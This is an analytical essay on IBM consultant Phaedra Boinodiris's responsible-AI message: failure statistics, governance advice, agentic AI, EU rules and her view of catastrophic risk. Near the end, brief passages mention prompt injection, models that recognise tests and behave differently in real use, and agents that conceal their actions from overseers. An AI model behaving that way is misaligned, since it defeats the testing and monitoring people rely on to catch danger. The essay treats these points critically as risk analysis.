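IBM's 16% comes closest to supporting Boinodiris, because it means 84% of projects never reached the whole company. But a tool that helps the only department that needs it is hardly a failure. The S&P figure is a better test of her claim that projects get stuck. It matches Gartner's, with about 46% of trials never reaching production in both surveys. The 95% figure is the least reliable. Amla (2025), in *The five principles of AI proof-of-concept success*, doubts it because the sample was small and most organisations don't track such results systematically.

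Boinodiris could fairly say that about half of AI trials lead to nothing and that most projects disappoint the people who paid for them, which would be enough to support her point.

Her three reasons are better supported than the number she gives. Gartner found in 2022 that organisations struggled to connect their algorithms to business value, which matches her point about strategy. It also found that 72% had or could get the AI talent they needed, which counts against her point about skills. By 2025, however, 67% of the executives in IBM's survey were struggling to find skilled people for AI ethics work.

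Her argument depends on a lack of trust being the reason AI projects fail, and the evidence for that is less direct. In the same survey, 56% of organisations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a key barrier to adopting AI. That figure combines four concerns and doesn't measure how many projects failed because of them. At an AI summit in February 2026, presenters from the technology company Kainos said that only 30% of AI projects reach production and also blamed a lack of trust, but Digital Watch's *Building Sovereign and Responsible AI Beyond Proof of Concepts* (2026) records no source for the 30% figure.

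### Does her advice work?

Boinodiris doesn't name her clients, and neither she nor IBM seems to have published any results from the school or police projects. IBM also sells what she recommends, so an executive who can't answer her question about accountability is a potential customer. IBM's *Trust in AI requires human accountability*, whose wording closely matches hers, describes a consulting project of three to six months. The project starts with training on the client's own uses of AI, and includes a trial of IBM's governance software, watsonx.governance, and recommendations on staff and processes.

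*AI ethics in action* describes what may be the nearest thing to a published outcome. Data scientists at an unnamed pharmaceutical company built a model to infer employees' skills. Boinodiris described a similar model to Santos two months after the report came out, though the client may not be the same. The early results were good enough for the company to extend the project to all its staff. It then found that it needed human resources staff, lawyers and psychologists as well as data scientists, and that employees trusted the results more readily if they knew where the data came from. This supports her advice, but the report gives no figures.

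The strongest claim that governance raises profits comes from the 2025 IBM and Notre Dame study. Companies in the top quarter for ethics spending, as a share of their AI budgets, reported 34% higher operating profit from AI in 2023 than those in the bottom quarter. The 34% compares percentage changes in profit, so it could mean a rise of 8% instead of 6%. Executives estimated the figures, and companies that are good at AI may also spend more on ethics. According to the study, ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefit. IBM's AI ethics board, on which Boinodiris represents the consulting business, sponsored the research.

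Independent experts give similar advice. In CXOTalk's *Harvard Business School Professor* (2023), Iavor Bojinov recommends audits for bias and clear accountability for failures. Knowledge at Wharton proposes linking bonuses to safe use of AI as well as fast launches. Neither measured whether companies that follow this advice get better results.

There is a good case for her advice even if it never raises profits. The 2025 study describes a financial company, also unnamed, whose governance team reviewed a loan-pricing algorithm. The team checked whether each of the 165 facts the algorithm used about applicants could plausibly affect their ability to repay. It found no such link for three of them, so the company removed those three. The review required people with the time to check every fact and the authority to insist on the change.

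## How has her message changed since 2019, and what does she say about catastrophic risk?

Boinodiris was already making her main argument in November 2019. On a panel at the KMWorld conference, she warned that people with honourable intentions can build their biases into AI, where the bias gets "calcified" without anyone recognising it. KMWorld's *Looking at the future of knowledge management*, which reports the discussion, gives her no title in AI ethics. It lists her as a member of IBM's Academy of Technology, with blockchain, games, design and Watson (IBM's AI brand) as her subjects.

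Her example was a phone app that detected when a driver hit a pothole and reported it to the city for repair. People who downloaded it tended to be better off, so the city fixed their streets. The example works better than the count of 188 biases that she later adopted, because the unfair result didn't require any driver or programmer to be prejudiced. She was also cheerful about the remedy, saying "This is all fixable."

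### From "all fixable" to "no easy button"

The evidence for the next two years is thinner and comes mainly from an attendee's notes. Above and Beyond KM's *Responsible AI, Ethics and Inclusive Design* (2020) covers a panel she shared with speakers from Microsoft and the software company Keeeb. The notes describe her role in IBM's trust practice as new in November 2020, which makes the 2019 founding date in one speakers' listing seem a little early. They rarely identify who made which point, but two of the panel's ideas later became regular parts of her message. One was teaching AI ethics in middle and high schools. The other was the diversity prediction theorem, already misstated as the claim that a more diverse crowd always gets closer to the truth.

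Her own views are clearer in Above and Beyond KM's *AI Practice and Ethics for KM* (2021), which covers her conversation with Dave Snowden, chief scientific officer of The Cynefin Co. She called trust in AI a sociological rather than a technological challenge. Her colleagues had already adapted design thinking to look for a model's unintended effects. They then tried to replace the harmful effects with good ones, which she called "ethical hacking". Her workshops still included the search for unintended effects in 2025.

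Snowden challenged her more than her podcast hosts did. When she asked for ethics lessons from high school onwards, he replied that people also need processes that train them to be ethical. When she suggested that chief diversity officers look at who sits on development teams and ethics boards, he said that organisations had concentrated on visible diversity and ignored differences in attitude. A similar problem affects her maths, which is about differences in people's guesses, not their backgrounds.

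By November 2022, she was making most of her familiar points. According to KMWorld, she said in a workshop that month that over 70% of the work is finding the right data, that people need to "unlearn" old assumptions, and that AI should augment human intelligence. She had also stressed trust, bias and company culture on Smart Talks that June. But her tone had changed since 2019: "There is no easy button; it's hard work." In 2025 she told Pondering AI that what people most underestimate is how hard AI is to get right. A fixable problem can still be hard, but the later message better prepares executives for the effort and expense.

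Generative AI changed her examples in 2024 more than it changed her argument. She still blamed the choice of training data and the narrow group of people who make that choice. That December she ranked literacy ahead of accountability, though only the ranking was new. She explained the concern more fully on Pondering AI, saying that anyone can now use these tools, often without understanding them and without anyone being accountable for the output, which she called "a dangerous mix". She feared that people would assume all of a model's output was correct.

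This fear also improved her account of why AI projects fail. She used to blame a lack of trust, but in IBM's undated interview *Agentic AI and what we should understand*, she says that people either don't trust the AI or are "OVERLY trusting" of it. A campaign to raise trust would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

In the same interview, she puts the failure rate at 75%, down from the 85% she gave on Pondering AI. The new figure fits IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives, in which a quarter of AI projects delivered the expected return. It is the best supported of her failure rates if "fail" means falling short of that return. The 75% figure also suggests the interview dates from 2025 or later.

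Her job titles are a poor guide to her views. In 2020 she was already an executive consultant for "Trustworthy and Responsible Systems". Smart Talks with IBM introduced her in 2022 as "Trust in AI Practice Leader", and Infosys in 2024 as global lead for trustworthy AI. Pondering AI's page used both "trustworthy" and "responsible" in 2025. KMWorld's *Connect with Phaedra Boinodiris* gives her current title as "Global Leader for Responsible AI".

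### Energy, water and AI agents

In December 2024, Boinodiris listed environmental impact among AI's "very real" issues. She was later more specific on Pondering AI, where she talked about the energy used to train models and the water used to cool data centres. She had just praised AI's uses in California's wildfires, such as predicting fires and helping victims claim federal aid by estimating their losses from a video of a room. She gave no figures for the environmental impact or the benefits, so her listeners couldn't compare them.

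Agentic AI is the larger addition to her message. She describes it to IBM's interviewer as several models "strung together". In her everyday example, a traveller visiting Madrid gives the agent a budget of €50 and a walking limit of ten miles, and it plans the day and makes the reservations. She also describes systems IBM has built for banks, which sort customers' complaints by looking for words such as "injury", draft replies, and pass urgent cases to staff.

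On Pondering AI, she said that agents leave "fewer humans in the loop", and the bank example shows why that matters. Suppose a customer writes that a heater sent her son to hospital, but never uses the word "injury". If the first model marks the complaint as routine, the second may send a polite apology, and nobody at the bank will know that the heater is dangerous. Mistakes also accumulate. If five models in a chain are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time.

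Boinodiris returned to the subject at KMWorld in November 2025, where she said, "With greater autonomy comes greater risk," according to Enterprise AI World's *Understanding the Ethical Risks Associated with Different Types of AI*. She demonstrated prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text an AI system reads to make it misbehave. Such attacks go beyond her usual theme of well-meaning organisations causing harm by accident. But she also urged audience members who hadn't tried AI to start playing with it that day.

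Her remedies are mostly the ones she already recommended, including accountable leaders with a funded mandate. She tells IBM that companies without basic AI governance face a steeper learning curve if they try to "leapfrog" into agents, and that companies that do the groundwork can then move fast. She recommends a Gartner paper on making suppliers contractually accountable for what their AI does. Her most specific new recommendation is that agents should be "observable", so that people can track what they are doing. She doesn't say who should watch them, or how one person could keep up with hundreds.

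She doesn't seem to have made a substantial public statement of her own in 2026, though agents have become much more capable. She attended the North Carolina Artificial Intelligence Leadership Council's meeting on 9 June, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The council released its roadmap three weeks later, according to the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026), but the roadmap's 17 strategic goals are the work of the whole council.

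### Her praise for Europe

In December 2024, Boinodiris had just returned from speaking to a European audience and was "very inspired by the EU's bold vision for AI". She told IBM that Europe seemed to be "leading the charge in a lot of ways" on AI governance, and hoped other countries would follow. She admired its emphasis on human rights, including privacy, transparency and reducing bias, but acknowledged that the EU invested far less in AI than the United States.

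Much of her praise expressed hope for what the EU might do. She said it "could" show the world how to give experts in a field more control over training data, how to teach AI literacy across disciplines, and how to certify outside auditors who would hold organisations accountable for "rogue models". She also had a commercial interest in the subject, since IBM invites readers of its page to prepare for the EU's AI Act with the help of IBM Consulting.

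Europe has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). One set of duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the other from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. But the amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude images of people. That harm is close to the one a Girl Scout described to Boinodiris in 2023.

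The Act's literacy duty matters more to her argument. Since February 2025, the Act has required organisations that supply or use AI to take steps to ensure their staff understand it well enough. In the November 2025 Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing that requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage literacy. The final wording may differ, so companies should check the amended Act before they cancel any training. Boinodiris doesn't seem to have commented on the amendment.

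### "A red herring"

Kate Bevan ends each episode of the Infosys Knowledge Institute's *The AI Interrogator* by asking whether AI is going to kill us all. In April 2024, Boinodiris called the question "a red herring". She said the real risks were "much, much more obvious" and would come from "our own fallibility", not from "a Skynet or a Terminator". She added that most people don't understand how AI is made, that "black boxes aren't enough", and that the public should demand more from the companies that build it.

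Her answer took less than a minute at the end of a short podcast, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out position. The first of her two reasons is that other risks are more obvious. That is true, but an obvious risk isn't always the most serious one. For example, people could see factory smoke long before anyone measured carbon dioxide's effect on the climate.

Her second reason, human fallibility, isn't an argument against catastrophic risk. People who fear a catastrophe mostly expect it to come from human mistakes, such as a company giving great power to a system it doesn't understand. They also complain about black boxes. Boinodiris rejects the danger shown in films, but she doesn't answer the concern that human mistakes with AI could cause a catastrophe.

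Kate Devlin, an academic at King's College London, had answered the same question five months earlier in Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Navigating the AI Ethical Frontier with Dr. Kate Devlin* (2023). She said that AI is "absolutely not going to kill us all", and joked that she might regret saying so. Like Boinodiris, she preferred to talk about present problems, which for her included data privacy and the hidden work of people in countries such as Kenya who label images and moderate content.

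But Devlin made a stronger claim, that the chance of an existential threat from "some kind of sentient artificial intelligence" was so small "as to be non-existent". She said nobody she had spoken to in AI research or cognitive science believed in such a threat. She suspected that some leading companies were playing up the danger for competitive advantage.

Devlin may well be right about some companies' motives, but the danger could still be real. The word "sentient" is a bigger problem, because an AI system, like a computer virus, can do damage without having feelings. The people one academic has spoken to are also a skewed sample, the same flaw Boinodiris warns about in training data.

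### The case against her answer

Serious researchers had already publicly taken a different view from Devlin's contacts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is now mainly of historical interest. It contained no argument, so it is evidence only that experts took the risk seriously.

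The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, gives more of the reasoning. It considers "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems then lacked the abilities this would require, but were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. They found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report also covers fraud, cyberattacks and other current harms, so its readers can consider both present and future risks, although the phrase "red herring" implies that they must choose.

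Boinodiris's picture of AI as a mirror of people's biases fits poorly with a model that can recognise a test. Asking where the model's data came from, or whether the data represents everyone, would probably not reveal how the model behaves after the test.

Her concern about agents brings her closer to Bengio and colleagues, who also warn that agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. She made nearly the same point on Pondering AI. They all want someone to watch what agents do, but they differ on what can go wrong. In her examples, an agent makes a mistake that nobody catches, or an attacker hijacks it. She doesn't discuss an agent that hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it, and making agents "observable" is a much weaker safeguard against that kind of agent.

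Boinodiris doesn't seem to have revisited her 2024 answer. Neither Kimberly Nevala nor IBM's interviewer asked her about extinction, and Enterprise AI World's account of her KMWorld talk doesn't mention it. The next interviewer could ask her, without bringing up the Terminator, what an accountable executive should do about an agent that conceals its actions.
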